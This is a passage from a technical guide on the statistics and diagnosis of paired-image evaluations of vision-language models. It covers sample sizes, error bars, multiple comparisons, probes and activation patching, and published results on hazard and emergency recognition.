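### How many pairs are enough?

When *a* and *b* are both 70%, the standard error of the covariance is 0.21/√*N*. A shortfall has to be about twice that to be significant, but a true shortfall of exactly that size would reach significance only about half the time. To detect it 80% of the time, it has to be 2.8 standard errors. (Kotawala uses the same multiplier for comparing two models.)

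| Pairs | Standard error, in points | Smallest significant shortfall | Smallest shortfall detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 4.2 | 8.2 | 11.8 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 4.1 | 5.9 |
| 355 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 3.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.9 |

At this accuracy the largest possible shortfall is 9 points, so 25 pairs are enough to detect only the most extreme dependence. With so few pairs, *m*² is also about 0.4 points too high on average.

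Accurate models need far more pairs. Setting 2.8 standard errors equal to the largest possible shortfall, (1 − *m*)², and solving for *N* gives:

*N* = (2.8*m*/(1 − *m*))²

Detecting the largest possible shortfall takes about 43 pairs for a model with 70% accuracy and 635 for one with 90%. The more accurate model needs more pairs because the evidence for a shortfall is a lack of pairs with both answers wrong, and at 90% accuracy independence predicts only one such pair in 100. For either model, detecting a shortfall half as large as the maximum takes four times as many pairs.

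Pass marks make small samples look more decisive than they are, so an estimate with an interval is more informative than a pass or a fail. Jiang and Zhai checked how reliably they could find the shortest line of people at which a model's agreement with itself drops below 85%. For GPT-5, a fresh set of 200 pairs per length would give the same answer only half the time. Even with 3,200 pairs per length, the chance was below two thirds, because the model's agreement was close to 85% at that line length.

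### Mistakes in the error bars

The baseline *m*² should not be treated as a known constant, because it is estimated from the same images as *J*. A sample that happens to contain easy images raises both, so much of the error cancels when one is subtracted from the other. In Table A, testing 40 pairs out of 100 against a fixed rate of 49% ignores this and gives a *z* of only −1.8, so the tester would miss a very clear effect. If the baseline comes from different images, such as a published score on another benchmark, the errors don't cancel, and the uncertainty of that score has to be added.

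Resampling images instead of pairs is worse, because it breaks the link between the two images in each pair, which is the relationship being tested. If the tester draws the emergencies and the safe scenes separately and pairs them in the order drawn, Table A's joint accuracy averages 49% and the shortfall disappears.

Ignoring the pairing can also make an interval for *a* − *b* too narrow. The variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance, and on answer-changing pairs the covariance may be negative. In Table A, the correct margin of error for *a* − *b* is ±15 points, and ignoring the pairing gives ±13. When two models answer the same questions, ignoring the pairing usually has the opposite effect. *Decision models for UAVBench and the viability of edge deployment* (2026) treats such runs as independent and notes that this makes its intervals wider than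 necessary, which is the cautious direction. This holds when the models tend to succeed on the same questions.

Pairs may also share a source. Suppose a tester makes five edits of each of 20 photographs. If a model leans towards "dangerous" on one photograph, it will probably do so in all five pairs, so the 100 pairs hold less information than 100 separate scenes would. The design effect measures the loss:

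design effect = 1 + (pairs per photograph − 1) × correlation within photographs

With a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 3, so the 100 pairs carry about as much information as 33 independent pairs. To account for this, the tester can resample photographs and keep all the pairs from each one together. *The Illusion of Grounding* (Basavaraj and Chandel, 2026) and *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026) do this for questions that share an image. Fisher's test and the simple shuffle assume that each pair comes from a separate scene, so when pairs share photographs, the tester should also bootstrap the covariance by resampling photographs.

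A small correlation matters when the groups are large. Kotawala compared two neighbouring models on a leaderboard for MMLU-Pro, a test with 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. Their scores differed by 6.6 points, and 432 questions would be enough to detect this gap if the questions were independent. The correlation within subjects was only 0.036, but with about 859 questions per subject, it raised the requirement to 13,621 questions, more than the whole test contains. Fourteen subjects are too few to measure the correlation precisely, so 13,621 is a rough estimate.

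### Testing many models

Suppose a tester checks 17 models that have no real shortfall. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one result with *p* < 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95¹⁷, or 58%.

The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the threshold by the number of tests. Holm's method gives the same protection and finds more real effects. The tester sorts the *p*-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/17, the next with 0.05/16, and so on, stopping at the first *p*-value that exceeds its threshold.

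The correction for multiple comparisons has to cover every test that was run. The software package *evalci* (2026) enforces this by correcting over all comparisons, not only those the user might want to report. Choosing the best of many models before testing is a subtler version of the same problem, and *Decision models for UAVBench* states that its own tests don't account for it.

Correcting for multiple comparisons can change a test's conclusion. *The Cost of Language* (2026) altered the internal processing of Qwen2.5-VL-7B and measured the effect on six visual tasks. The combined result had *p* = 0.025, but no individual task's result was significant after Bonferroni correction. Splitting a paired test into many categories carries the same risk and also reduces precision. Kotawala calculates that correcting for 40 comparisons roughly doubles the number of items needed.

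When 17 models show a shortfall on the same pairs, the 17 results are not independent. Zhang found that the same images tend to have little effect on different models' output. When he ranked images by how much blurring them changed each model's output, the rankings from two models had an average correlation of 0.40, where 0 would mean no relation. Some of the agreement between models therefore comes from the choice of images, and testing whether the result holds more widely requires new pairs.

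### Dropping pairs with unreadable answers

Dropping every pair with an unreadable answer is safe only if such answers occur at random, which they often don't. Jiang and Zhai limited replies to 20 tokens, and Gemma-4-31B often reached the limit while still writing out its reasoning. Over nine sets of puzzles, it gave the same answer to both versions in 91.6% of the readable pairs, but the figure fell to 72.9% when unreadable answers were counted as disagreements.

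Unreadable replies can also be more common for one version of a question than the other. On one set of puzzles with 128 people, 29% of Gemma's replies to the original wording were unreadable, compared with 84% for the reworded version. If unreadable replies count as wrong, McNemar's test will find a large difference between the versions caused by reply format rather than reasoning.

In *Seeing Is Not Checking*, Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026) count replies that ran out of space toward the total and report them as part of a separate category. For a paired test, the tester should run each statistical test under both rules described earlier for refusals. If the two versions disagree, the result depends on how the missing answers are counted.

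### What repeated answers add

When a model's answers vary from run to run, repeated samples can separate that random variation from stable differences between scenes. For each pair, let *p* now be the model's chance of being right on the first image and *q* its chance on the second. Because the sessions are separate, the random part of one answer has nothing to do with the random part of the other. It follows that:

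Cov(*X*, *Y*) = Cov(*p*, *q*)

Randomness in the answers can hide a dependence but not create one. If correctness really is dependent across pairs, the cause is some lasting difference between the scenes.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the variance of a model's scores in the same way, into data noise, which comes from the choice of questions, and prediction noise, which comes from random answers. For one side of the pairs:

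*a*(1 − *a*) = variance of *p* between scenes + average of *p*(1 − *p*)

In the earlier example, scenes lean towards "dangerous" or "safe", and the model has a 90% chance of being right on one image and 50% on the other. Its accuracy is 70% on each side, so the total variance is 0.21. Only 0.04 of that comes from differences between scenes, and the other 0.17 is randomness.

The true shortfall in that example is 4 points. With 100 pairs and one answer per image, the standard error is 2.1 points and the expected *z* is −1.9, just short of significance. With ten answers per image, the random part shrinks to 0.017, the standard error drops to (0.04 + 0.017)/√100, or about 0.6 points, and the expected *z* becomes −7. Reaching the same *z* with one answer per image would take nearly 1,400 pairs.

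To estimate the random part from *K* answers per image, the tester calculates the share of correct answers for each image, *s*, and averages *s*(1 − *s*) × *K*/(*K* − 1) over the images. The test for dependence is the same as before, except that the tester shuffles the values of *s* instead of single results.

However, the ten answers all concern the same scene. A model that always gives the same answer would produce ten identical copies of each pair, and counting them as 1,000 pairs would multiply *z* by 3.2 without adding any evidence. Error bars based on the spread between runs leave out the uncertainty from the choice of scenes. As *LAGO* (2026) points out, repeated runs of a deterministic system have no spread, but that doesn't show how the system would do on other images.

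Repeating an unchanged question also gives a useful reference for answer-preserving pairs, as with GPT-4.1 earlier. GPT-5-mini changed its answer on 33% of Jiang and Zhai's reworded puzzles, but also on 25% of puzzles that they sent twice unchanged. If answers to the two wordings are equally unpredictable, rewording accounts for at most about 8 of the 33 percentage points. Jiang and Zhai warn that they may not be, which can be checked by repeating both versions.

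### What to report

- The number of pairs, the number of separate scenes or source photographs, and how the tester chose them.
- Which images form the first side, and the counts of all four outcomes, with refusals and unreadable answers listed separately.
- *a*, *b* and *J*, and the shortfall from each baseline with a 95% interval.
- The test used for each claim, its exact *p*-value, and whether the resampling drew pairs or photographs.
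- How many models, prompts and categories the tester tried, including any left out of the results, and the correction used.
- The number of answers per image, the decoding settings, and how often the model agreed with itself on an identical prompt.
- The smallest shortfall that the test could reliably have detected, especially if it found none.

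## Finding the cause of a shortfall

A shortfall from the squared baseline shows that a model gives both images in a pair the same answer too often, but not why. Suppose a worker stands close to an excavator in one image and far from it in the other, and the model calls both scenes hazardous. There are three possible causes:

- The difference is *unregistered*. Nothing inside the model reflects how far away the worker is.
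- The difference is *unused*. The model's internal vectors reflect the distance, but the distance has no effect on the answer.
- The difference is *outweighed*. The distance pushes the model towards the right answer, but a leaning towards "hazardous" is stronger.

All three causes lead to the same errors, so the four outcome counts don't show which one is responsible. Each has a different remedy. If the model doesn't register the difference between the images, it needs a better vision encoder or sharper images. If it registers the difference but doesn't use it, it needs training that rewards using it. If it uses the difference but other influences outweigh it, moving the cut-off between the two answers may be enough to help.

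In the score model described earlier, *d* is the effect of the differing detail on the model's score and *t* is the scene tendency. If the model doesn't register the difference, or registers it but doesn't use it, *d* is about zero. If the model uses the difference but the scene tendency outweighs it, *d* is positive but smaller than *t*.

### Five checks

| Check | Unregistered | Unused | Outweighed |
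|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question about the changed detail | Wrong | Often right | Often right |
| Probe of the internal vectors | About chance | Above chance | Above chance |
| Model's score for each answer | Doesn't follow the detail | Doesn't follow the detail | Follows the detail, but stays on one side of the cut-off |

The other two checks, a blank image and the removal of the key object, help to find where a leaning comes from.

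The tester can also ask a plain question about the detail that was edited. If the test question is "Can I cross now?" and the edit turns a traffic light red, the plain question is "Is the traffic light red?" The tester has to ask it about both images. This check takes the least effort and works on any model. However, the plain question directs the model to the traffic light, which the test question doesn't do. A model that answers it correctly can detect the colour, but may still have missed it when answering the test question.

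A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict the changed detail from the model's internal vectors. Zhou averaged the vectors at one layer over all positions and trained a probe to tell near workers from far ones. Both images in a pair have to go in the same set, either training or test, so that the probe is never tested on a scene it was trained on.

Probes at several stages can show where information gets lost. *Response Wide Shut?* (Chandhok, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compared models' final answers with probes on the vision encoder, the connector and the language model's output. *Vision language models are blind* (2024) probed two models on tasks such as judging whether two circles overlap. The vectors before and after the connector held enough information to solve the tasks, yet the models often answered wrongly.

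A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information, and the probe may have detected another feature that correlates with the detail. *Seen but Unsaid* (2026) therefore recommends comparing the probe's results with those on a control task, such as one with arbitrary labels. It also warns that a gap in accuracy between the probe and the model's answers isn't evidence of a deeper failure if adjusting the model's output closes the gap.

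**The score for each answer.** Before a model answers, it assigns a probability to each possible answer. The tester can turn these into one score, such as the log-odds of "hazard":

*S* = log(P(hazard) / P(safe))

The model answers "hazard" when *S* is above zero. The tester counts the pairs in which the hazardous image has the higher score. If the detail has no effect, this should happen in about half of them. When an answer consists of several tokens, as "HAZARD" does for Qwen2.5-VL, the tester has to multiply the probabilities of all the tokens. Some commercial models don't provide these probabilities. The share of "hazard" answers over repeated runs is a rough substitute, but it is useless for a model that always gives the same answer.

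Replacing both images with plain gray shows how far the prompt alone pushes the model towards one answer. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues used blanks to check a set of 57 pairs in which the image stays the same and one word of the user's request changes. Qwen2.5-VL-32B judged 43 pairs correctly with the image, 23 with no image, 17 with a gray image and 42 with a written caption instead of the image. InternVL3-8B judged 39 correctly with the image, but it did worse with no image (16) than with a gray one (23), the reverse of Qwen's result, so it is worth trying both.

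The tester can also edit out the key object and leave the rest of the scene unchanged. If the leaning disappears, the object was causing it. Alternatively, the tester can keep the object and mask the background. *Vision Language Models Are Biased* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) did this with pictures of familiar things that had one feature altered, such as a chicken with three legs or an Adidas logo with four stripes. Five leading models of 2025 answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly but averaged only 17% accuracy when counting in the altered ones. Masking the background raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, so the background caused some of the errors, but most remained.

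A bias like this always favours the unaltered picture, so in a paired test it would produce a large gap between *a* and *b*, not a negative covariance.

### A leaning that outweighs the evidence

Zhou ran most of these checks on two open models, using the 355 excavator pairs. Zhou prompted the models to judge whether the visible worker was close enough to the machine to be struck, and to answer only HAZARD or SAFE. The accuracies and baselines below are calculated from the published counts.

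| | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3.5-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 47 | 0 |
| "Hazard" twice | 253 | 355 |
| "Safe" twice | 45 | 0 |
| Answers swapped | 10 | 0 |
| *a* (near images) | 84.5% | 100% |
| *b* (far images) | 25.9% | 0% |
| *J* | 13.2% | 0% |
| Squared baseline, *m*² | 30.5% | 25.0% |
| Product baseline, *ab* | 21.9% | 0% |

InternVL3.5 never changed its answer, so from these counts alone one might conclude that it is blind to the worker's position.

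The scores rule that out, because Qwen2.5-VL gave the image with the nearer worker the higher hazard score in 79% of pairs, and InternVL3.5 did so in 73%. But both models' average scores for far scenes were already well above zero. Qwen2.5-VL's average was 0.68, and moving the worker close added 0.62. InternVL3.5's average was 8.03, almost eight times the 1.03 added by moving the worker close. So Qwen2.5-VL called 74% of far scenes hazardous, and InternVL3.5 called all of them hazardous.

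The worker's distance from the machine made little difference. Among the far scenes, Qwen2.5-VL raised a false alarm in 78% of the quarter with the closest workers and 66% of the quarter with the most distant, where the worker was at least 3.5 machine sizes away.

Probes recovered the worker's position more accurately than the models' answers did. A probe on a late layer of Qwen2.5-VL averaged 75% accuracy over near and far images, compared with 55% for the model's own answers. For InternVL3.5, the probe averaged 83% and the answers 50%. InternVL3.5 had the higher probe accuracy but less accurate answers, so a stronger encoding of distance would not have been enough to fix the answers.

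Removing the worker showed what caused the leaning, and the cause differed between the models. Qwen2.5-VL called 11% of the empty scenes hazardous, 76% of those with a distant worker, and 85% of those with a nearby worker. These figures come from the generated text, so they differ slightly from those above. The answer should stay "safe" when a distant worker is added, but it must have changed in at least 65% of the scenes. Moving the worker changed the answer in only 16% of pairs (57 of 355). Adding a worker anywhere affected the score 2.4 times as much as moving him close.

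InternVL3.5 also called every scene without a worker hazardous. Adding a worker had 3.2 times the effect of moving him, but an excavator in view and a prompt about being struck were enough to make the model answer "hazardous". In a small set of photographs with a worker and no excavator, it still called 52% hazardous.

Zhou concludes that both models see the worker and the machine and encode the distance between them, but base their verdict on the combination of the two objects. The evidence from the edited pairs is strong, though one result is harder to reconcile with this conclusion. Qwen2.5-VL reported a visible worker in only 55% of the 355 far images but called 263 of them hazardous, so it answered "hazard" in at least 69 images where it had reported no worker. Zhou argues that missing a worker can't explain a false alarm, because it removes the reason for one. That would be true of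 a sensible model. Qwen2.5-VL did call some empty scenes hazardous, but only about 39, so in roughly 30 scenes or more, a worker that it didn't report when asked still changed its verdict, which means that a "no" doesn't prove the model failed to register the detail.

The diagnosis is much less certain for real photographs. On the 140 unedited photographs, Qwen2.5-VL flagged 65 of the 70 hazards and cleared only 8 of the 70 safe scenes, so the false alarms are not a product of the editing. But the probe that had worked on the edited pairs ranked a hazardous and a safe photograph correctly only 52% of the time, about the same as chance. It had been trained on single, upright workers pasted along one strip of ground, while real sites have crowds, odd angles and people half hidden behind machines. The model may well not register the distance in many of those photographs.

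### Trying to correct the leaning

If a single component caused the model's bias, disabling it should stop the false alarms on far scenes without affecting the near ones. Zhou tried disabling groups of attention heads (components that move information between positions) and 101 individual neurons. He also tried pushing the model's internal vectors away from the direction associated with false alarms.

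Any change that makes the model less likely to answer "hazard" will reduce false alarms, so Zhou compared each attempt with simply moving the cut-off. Disabling one promising group of heads raised accuracy on far scenes by 15 points but lowered it on near scenes by 10 points, the same trade-off as moving the cut-off. The attempts on neurons did no better, and the push changed almost nothing. The leaning toward "hazard" seems to be spread across the network.

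One attempt at correction worked better than moving the cut-off. It pushed the model towards "safe" only when the probe judged that the worker was far away. In this version of the experiment, the uncorrected model had an accuracy of 0.22 on far scenes (*specificity*) and 0.86 on near scenes (*sensitivity*). The correction raised specificity to 0.58 and lowered sensitivity to 0.78. Moving the cut-off to reach the same sensitivity gave a specificity of only 0.36.

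Zhou doesn't report joint accuracy after the correction, but with these accuracies, the limits derived earlier imply that it was at least 35%, compared with at most 22% before the correction. Moving the cut-off to the same sensitivity could have produced a joint accuracy of at most about 36%, and only if the model also got the near scene right in every pair where it got the far scene right.

The warning in *Seen but Unsaid* applies here too. Averaged over near and far scenes, the uncorrected Qwen2.5-VL scored 54%, or 65% with the best possible cut-off, while the probe scored 75%. A badly placed cut-off therefore accounts for about half of the gap between what the model encodes and what it answers. Using the probe to steer the model raised its score to 67.5%, so taking the probe's own answers would have worked better. The probe also failed on real photographs, so for now this correction is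 a test of the diagnosis rather than a repair. On InternVL3.5, steering changed no answers at any strength Zhou tried.

### Hazards that a model can see but misses

Models can also lean the other way. SSU-Bench, the test by Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues that includes the traffic-light pair, has 60 image pairs, each with a plain question about the edited region. The models judge whether the image and request together are safe. The published totals are enough to calculate all four outcomes and both baselines.

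| | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | InternVL3-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question right on both images | 51 | 48 | 48 |
| Safety verdict right on both images | 28 | 15 | 23 |
| "Safe" twice | 24 | 37 | 15 |
| "Unsafe" twice | 8 | 6 | 22 |
| Verdicts swapped | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| *J* for the safety verdict | 46.7% | 25.0% | 38.3% |
| Squared baseline | 53.8% | 37.0% | 47.8% |
| Product baseline | 52.0% | 30.3% | 47.5% |

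All three models fall short of both baselines. Chance is an unlikely explanation even with only 60 pairs, since the *z*-scores for the covariance are between −2.5 and −3.4. Poor perception is also unlikely, because in 61 of the 78 cases where the models judged an unsafe image safe, they answered the plain question about the same image correctly. Two newer models showed the same pattern. Gemma-4-26B answered the plain question correctly for 25 of the 32 hazards it missed, and Muse-Glimmer-30B did so for 22 of 24.

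To find out where the hazard gets lost, Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues used *activation patching*. They ran a model on both images in a pair and copied some of its internal vectors from the safe run into the unsafe one, at one layer at a time. If the verdict then switched to "safe", those vectors carried it. In pairs that the models judged correctly, the verdict moved through the network in three stages:

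1. In the early layers, the vectors for the edited region carried much of it. Copying an equal number of vectors from elsewhere in the image had almost no effect.
2. In the middle layers, the vectors for the text after the image carried it. This text is identical in both runs, so its vectors can differ only because they have taken in information from the image.
3. From a point between 54% and 70% of the way through, depending on the model, the vector at the last position carried almost all of it.

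When the models missed hazards they could detect, the first stage still worked normally. The vectors for the edited region changed as much as in correctly judged pairs. But the vectors for the text after the image changed only 9–20% as much, compared with 75–85% when the researchers asked the plain question about the same images. Information about the traffic light's colour reaches the text when the question is about the light, but mostly doesn't when the question is whether it is safe to cross. This is an unused difference, and it means that a correct answer to a plain question doesn't show that the model will use the same information to judge safety.

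The researchers then strengthened this step by increasing the text's attention to the parts of the image that pushed it most towards "unsafe". Across the three models, the number of correctly judged pairs rose from 66 to 93 out of 180, and the models flagged 32 of the 59 hazards that they had previously detected but not flagged. Moving the cut-off, increasing attention to the whole image, and pushing directly towards "unsafe" each gave at most 78 correct pairs.

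So the cut-off contributed less to the problem here than the failure to pass on what the image showed. It still contributed, since the models' scores ranked a random safe image above a random unsafe one 77–83% of the time. The edited detail therefore had some effect on most verdicts, though often too little to change the answer.

### Does the vision encoder lose the difference?

In these two studies, the models mostly detected the difference between the images. Researchers disagree about whether models detect the difference in MMVP, whose image pairs have nearly identical CLIP embeddings.

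*Eyes Wide Shut?* attributes the shortfall to the image encoder. It argues that if CLIP turns two visibly different images into nearly the same vector, a language model that depends on CLIP has little information to tell them apart. The paper sorts the MMVP questions into nine kinds of visual detail, such as orientation, counting and viewpoint. Larger CLIP models trained on more data improved clearly on only two of the nine. Where CLIP did badly, models built on it tended to do badly too, with a correlation above 0.7 for LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP.

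That correlation is based on nine points, so at a value of 0.7, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.07 to 0.93. It could also arise if some kinds of detail are hard for every model. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which the researchers mixed in vectors from DINOv2, the encoder trained without text. Increasing DINOv2's share improved MMVP scores up to a point, but made the models worse at following instructions. Alternating the two encoders' vectors instead of adding them avoided most of that decline.

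Li, Koh and Du (2024) replied in *On Erroneous Agreements of CLIP Image Embeddings* that the information needed to tell similar images apart is often present but unused. Their main example is a test with pairs of photographs, such as one of a mug to the left of a plate and one of the mug to the right. CLIP's vectors for the two images in a pair have an average similarity above 0.99. In the full study, retitled *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP*, CLIP matched 49.0% of single images with the right caption and got both images right in 1.9% of pairs. LLaVA-1.5, which uses the same frozen encoder, scored 96.6% on single images and 93.2% on pairs.

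The explanation is that *Eyes Wide Shut?* measured similarity using only the vector that CLIP uses to match images to captions, which summarises the whole image. LLaVA-1.5 receives 576 vectors, one for each patch of the image. When Li and colleagues trained a version of LLaVA-1.5 that received only the summary vector, its joint accuracy on left and right was 8.7%, compared with 68.9% for a version trained the same way with all the patch vectors.

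It also matters whether the model has the question when it encodes the image. Li and colleagues converted LLaVA-1.5 into a system that matches images and captions as CLIP does. It got 95.1% of pairs right when its prompt included the question, and none when it didn't. A vector made without the question has to summarise the whole image, and these vectors evidently didn't preserve the difference between left and right.

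This shows that two images can have nearly identical summary vectors and still be easy to tell apart from the rest of the encoder's output, but it leaves open whether the encoder causes the failures on MMVP. When Li and colleagues generated answers with a method that gives the image more weight, LLaVA-1.5 gained 6 points on MMVP, about as much as it had gained from mixing in DINOv2. Both changes help, but neither brings a model that started near 25% close to the 91% or more that people reach.

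LLaVA-1.5 also had its own shortfall on the easier photographs. For objects on and under a table, it scored 76.2% on single images and 52.4% on pairs, against a squared baseline of 58.1%. The lowest possible joint accuracy with 76.2% on single images is 52.4%, so the model never got both images in a pair wrong. The encoder can't have lost the difference between the images in the pairs the model got right, but in the other half, the model chose the same caption for both images.

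*VLMs Need Words* (2026) suggests that models leave visual information unused because they learn to compare names instead. A model that has a name for a shape can skip the visual comparison, so it neglects details that have no name. The paper attributes this shortcut to training rather than to a limit of the models' design.

### When written reasoning outweighs the image

Models that write out their reasoning before answering can also be misled by the text they have already written. Shi and colleagues built the 800 image pairs of VS-Bench to test this. A model reasons about the first image in a pair. The researchers then add a sentence such as "Wait, let me check the image again", swap in the second image, and let the model continue. The correct answer is now the one that fits the second image.

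Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking answered 84–89% of the questions correctly when it saw either image alone. When the first image was swapped for the second, its accuracy fell to 34.1%, and it usually stuck to its conclusion from the first image. It did worse the more of its earlier reasoning remained. Versions trained to reason at length also did worse than ordinary versions of the same model. The reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-32B lost 48 points, while the ordinary version lost 18.

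The information in the new image was still available to the model. When a separate user message asked the 235-billion-parameter model to look again, with all its earlier reasoning still in place, its accuracy recovered to 85.4%. At the layer where Shi and colleagues compared the two, the user's message increased the model's attention to the image about twice as much as the model's own sentence about checking did. Directly doubling the attention weight on the image raised the accuracy of a smaller reasoning model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, from 36.6% to 54.8%, so too little attention was at least part of the cause.

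The experiment changes the image halfway through an answer, which doesn't happen in ordinary use, and it requires control over a model's reasoning that commercial services don't offer. In a normal paired test, the equivalent risk is a wrong first description. If a model begins with "the worker is standing beside the excavator" when he is far away, a later statement that it is checking the picture is poor evidence that it did. Testers who can read the reasoning should look at how the model first describes the detail that differs between the images.

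### What training changes

If a model can register a difference but doesn't use it, more training on questions about images may help. Ye and colleagues found that this depends on whether the questions can be answered without looking at the images. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries several answers to each question and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. In this case, answers were rewarded for being correct and in the right format.

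Copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, were first trained on ordinary geometry problems. Some copies got the real diagrams, while others got a caption, a plain gray rectangle or no image. All then took the same test with real diagrams.

| Training images | Gain in accuracy (from 17.5%) |
|---|---|
| Real diagrams | 23.8 points |
| Captions | 17.1 points |
| None | 13.7 points |
| Gray rectangles | 12.5 points |

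Training on gray rectangles instead of diagrams produced about half of the full gain on geometry questions, and nearly four fifths of it in a model with 7 billion parameters. The models made this gain without learning anything from pictures, though they still needed the diagrams at test time.

Ye and colleagues also tested the models on the 600 pairs of plots described earlier and found a lack of progress that was not visible in the benchmark score. Training on real diagrams raised joint accuracy by only 1.8 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. In two longer runs that also trained the vision encoder, accuracy on the geometry test rose from 17.5% to about 44–45%, while joint accuracy on the plots fell from 45.5% to about 41%.

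The researchers then built questions that require the image. A typical question is "Consider the point with the smallest y-coordinate. What is its x-coordinate?" The prompt doesn't name the point, so the model has to find it. The lowest point is at (−1, −1) in one plot and (6, −1) in its partner, so the answer changes from −1 to 6. The training set also included pairs in which the answer stays the same.

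The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL was trained on plots with 8 or 12 points. On new plots with 20 points, its accuracy at finding the target and reading its coordinate rose from 42.5% to 74.0% after 30 steps and 87.5% after 100. Joint accuracy on the 600 earlier pairs rose from 76.8% to 94.8%. This time, training on gray rectangles produced essentially no improvement. When the training images had a caption that revealed the answer, the gain on the 20-point plots fell from 32 percentage points to 12, although the model earned rewards just as easily.

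These runs also bear on the dispute over encoders. Ye and colleagues kept the encoder and the connector frozen, so the language model received the same vectors for each plot before and after training. Those vectors already contained the information needed for the extra right answers, and the language model learned to use it.

Coordinate plots differ greatly from photographs of building sites, and the benefit was limited even within the study. On tasks with other kinds of charts and tables, accuracy on pairs changed by at most 5.3 points. Training only on the plots also lowered accuracy on ordinary image questions from 50.9% to 41.9%. Training on a mixture of one third plots and two thirds ordinary questions avoided that loss, with an accuracy of 51.9%, and kept more than 80% of the gain in finding the target.

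## What paired tests have found in safety-relevant perception

Few of the published tests on emergencies, image moderation and radiology report both joint accuracy and the accuracy on each side of the pair. When joint accuracy is missing, the limits derived earlier narrow its possible range, sometimes enough to prove that it falls below the baseline. The baselines, limits and outcome counts in this section are calculated from the published figures and don't appear in the papers.

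### Emergency recognition

Choi and colleagues tested 17 models on VERI, their set of 100 pairs of emergencies and safe look-alikes. Fourteen were open models with 2 to 124 billion parameters, and the other three were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. All 17 date from 2024 or 2025. Each model gave a short reason with its answer.

The paper reports recall, the share of emergencies that a model called dangerous (*a*), and precision, the share of its "dangerous" answers that were right. Together they give the accuracy on safe scenes (*b*). GPT-4o had a recall of 0.98 and a precision of 0.645, so it called 98 of the 100 emergencies dangerous, and 98/0.645 = 152 images in all. The other 54 were safe scenes. It therefore judged 46 of the 100 safe scenes correctly, so *b* is 46%.

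The main text of Choi and colleagues' paper gives false alarm rates for GPT-4o and Claude that don't match the paper's table. The supplement lists 54 false alarms for GPT-4o and 66 for Claude, out of 100 safe scenes each. The count for GPT-4o is exactly what its recall and precision imply, so the table below uses the supplement's counts for *b*.

| Model | *a* (emergencies) | *b* (safe scenes) | *m*² | Possible range of *J* |
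|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 100% | 4% | 27.0% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 90% | 52% | 50.4% | 42–52% |
| InternVL3-8B | 80% | 69% | 55.5% | 49–69% |
| InternVL3-14B | 96% | 50% | 53.3% | 46–50% |
| Pixtral-Large (124B) | 98% | 43% | 49.7% | 41–43% |
| GPT-4o | 98% | 46% | 51.8% | 44–46% |

GPT-4o's joint accuracy must be 6 to 8 points below its squared baseline, no matter how its errors are distributed across the pairs. Over-warning alone explains this shortfall. The 52-point gap between *a* and *b* lowers joint accuracy by (0.52/2)², or 6.8 points, and covariance can raise or lower it by only about one point.

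InternVL3-8B made the fewest false alarms of the 17 models, but its two accuracies are not enough to determine whether its joint accuracy falls below the squared baseline. Its joint accuracy could be anywhere from 6 points below the baseline to 13 points above it, and the paper doesn't report the answers to each pair needed to calculate it. Among the 14 open models and GPT-4o, the two accuracies are enough to establish a shortfall for 11. The exceptions are InternVL3-8B, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, Pixtral-12B and Phi-3.5-vision.

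Larger models were not reliably better. In the Qwen family, false alarms fell from 96 with the 3-billion-parameter model to 48 with the 72-billion-parameter model, but missed emergencies rose from 0 to 10. In the InternVL3 family, the mid-sized model had 31 false alarms, while the smaller and larger ones had 55 and 50.

### What sets off the false alarms

Across all 17 models, 61% of the answers about safe scenes were false alarms. The rate was 66% for accidents, 67% for natural disasters and 50% for medical scenes. An earlier version of the paper, with 14 models, lists medical scenes as the worst category at 38% and natural disasters as the best at 27%. Those figures can't be shares of the safe scenes, because the same 14 models raised false alarms on 61.5% of safe scenes overall.

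Choi and colleagues sorted the false alarms by the model's written explanation. In about nine out of ten, the model described the scene correctly but exaggerated the risk. For a picture of people harvesting carrots, Qwen2.5-VL-32B's explanation cited their lack of gloves and safety goggles, and LLaVA-Next-7B's cited the risk that the soil might collapse and bury a man in the picture. In the rest, the model misread the picture, for example by mistaking a mannequin for a person. The written explanation may not reflect what caused the answer, so this split is only a rough guide to why the false alarms occurred.

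Every model raised a false alarm on the same seven safe scenes. If the models' errors were unrelated, that would happen to about one scene in 8,000, so these seven have something in common that sets off false alarms. Misreadings of the image account for most of the seven but only a minority of all false alarms. The seven include a flood on a poster, ketchup that looks like blood, and training mannequins.

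Indukuri, Eskandari and colleagues (2026), in *Hazard or Anomaly?*, suggest another cause of false alarms. They asked several models two separate questions, whether a scene was hazardous and whether it was unusual, and found that the models often mistook unusual scenes for dangerous ones. This could explain a false alarm about a CPR class, but it probably doesn't explain one about a carrot harvest.

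### Can a different cut-off fix over-warning?

Choi and colleagues tried a stricter prompt that told the models to answer "dangerous" only if there was a clear and immediate risk. False alarms fell, but the models missed more emergencies. One would expect this if the prompt moved the cut-off between the two answers without improving the models' ability to tell the scenes apart.

The supplement also reports results from directly changing the cut-off on the models' probabilities. At the best setting, missed emergencies outnumber false alarms for both InternVL3-8B and Phi-3.5-vision, so the figures don't support the supplement's conclusion that false alarms still dominate. InternVL3-8B has a precision of 0.78 and a recall of 0.63, which means about 18 false alarms and 37 missed emergencies. Phi-3.5-vision has about 24 false alarms and 29 missed emergencies.

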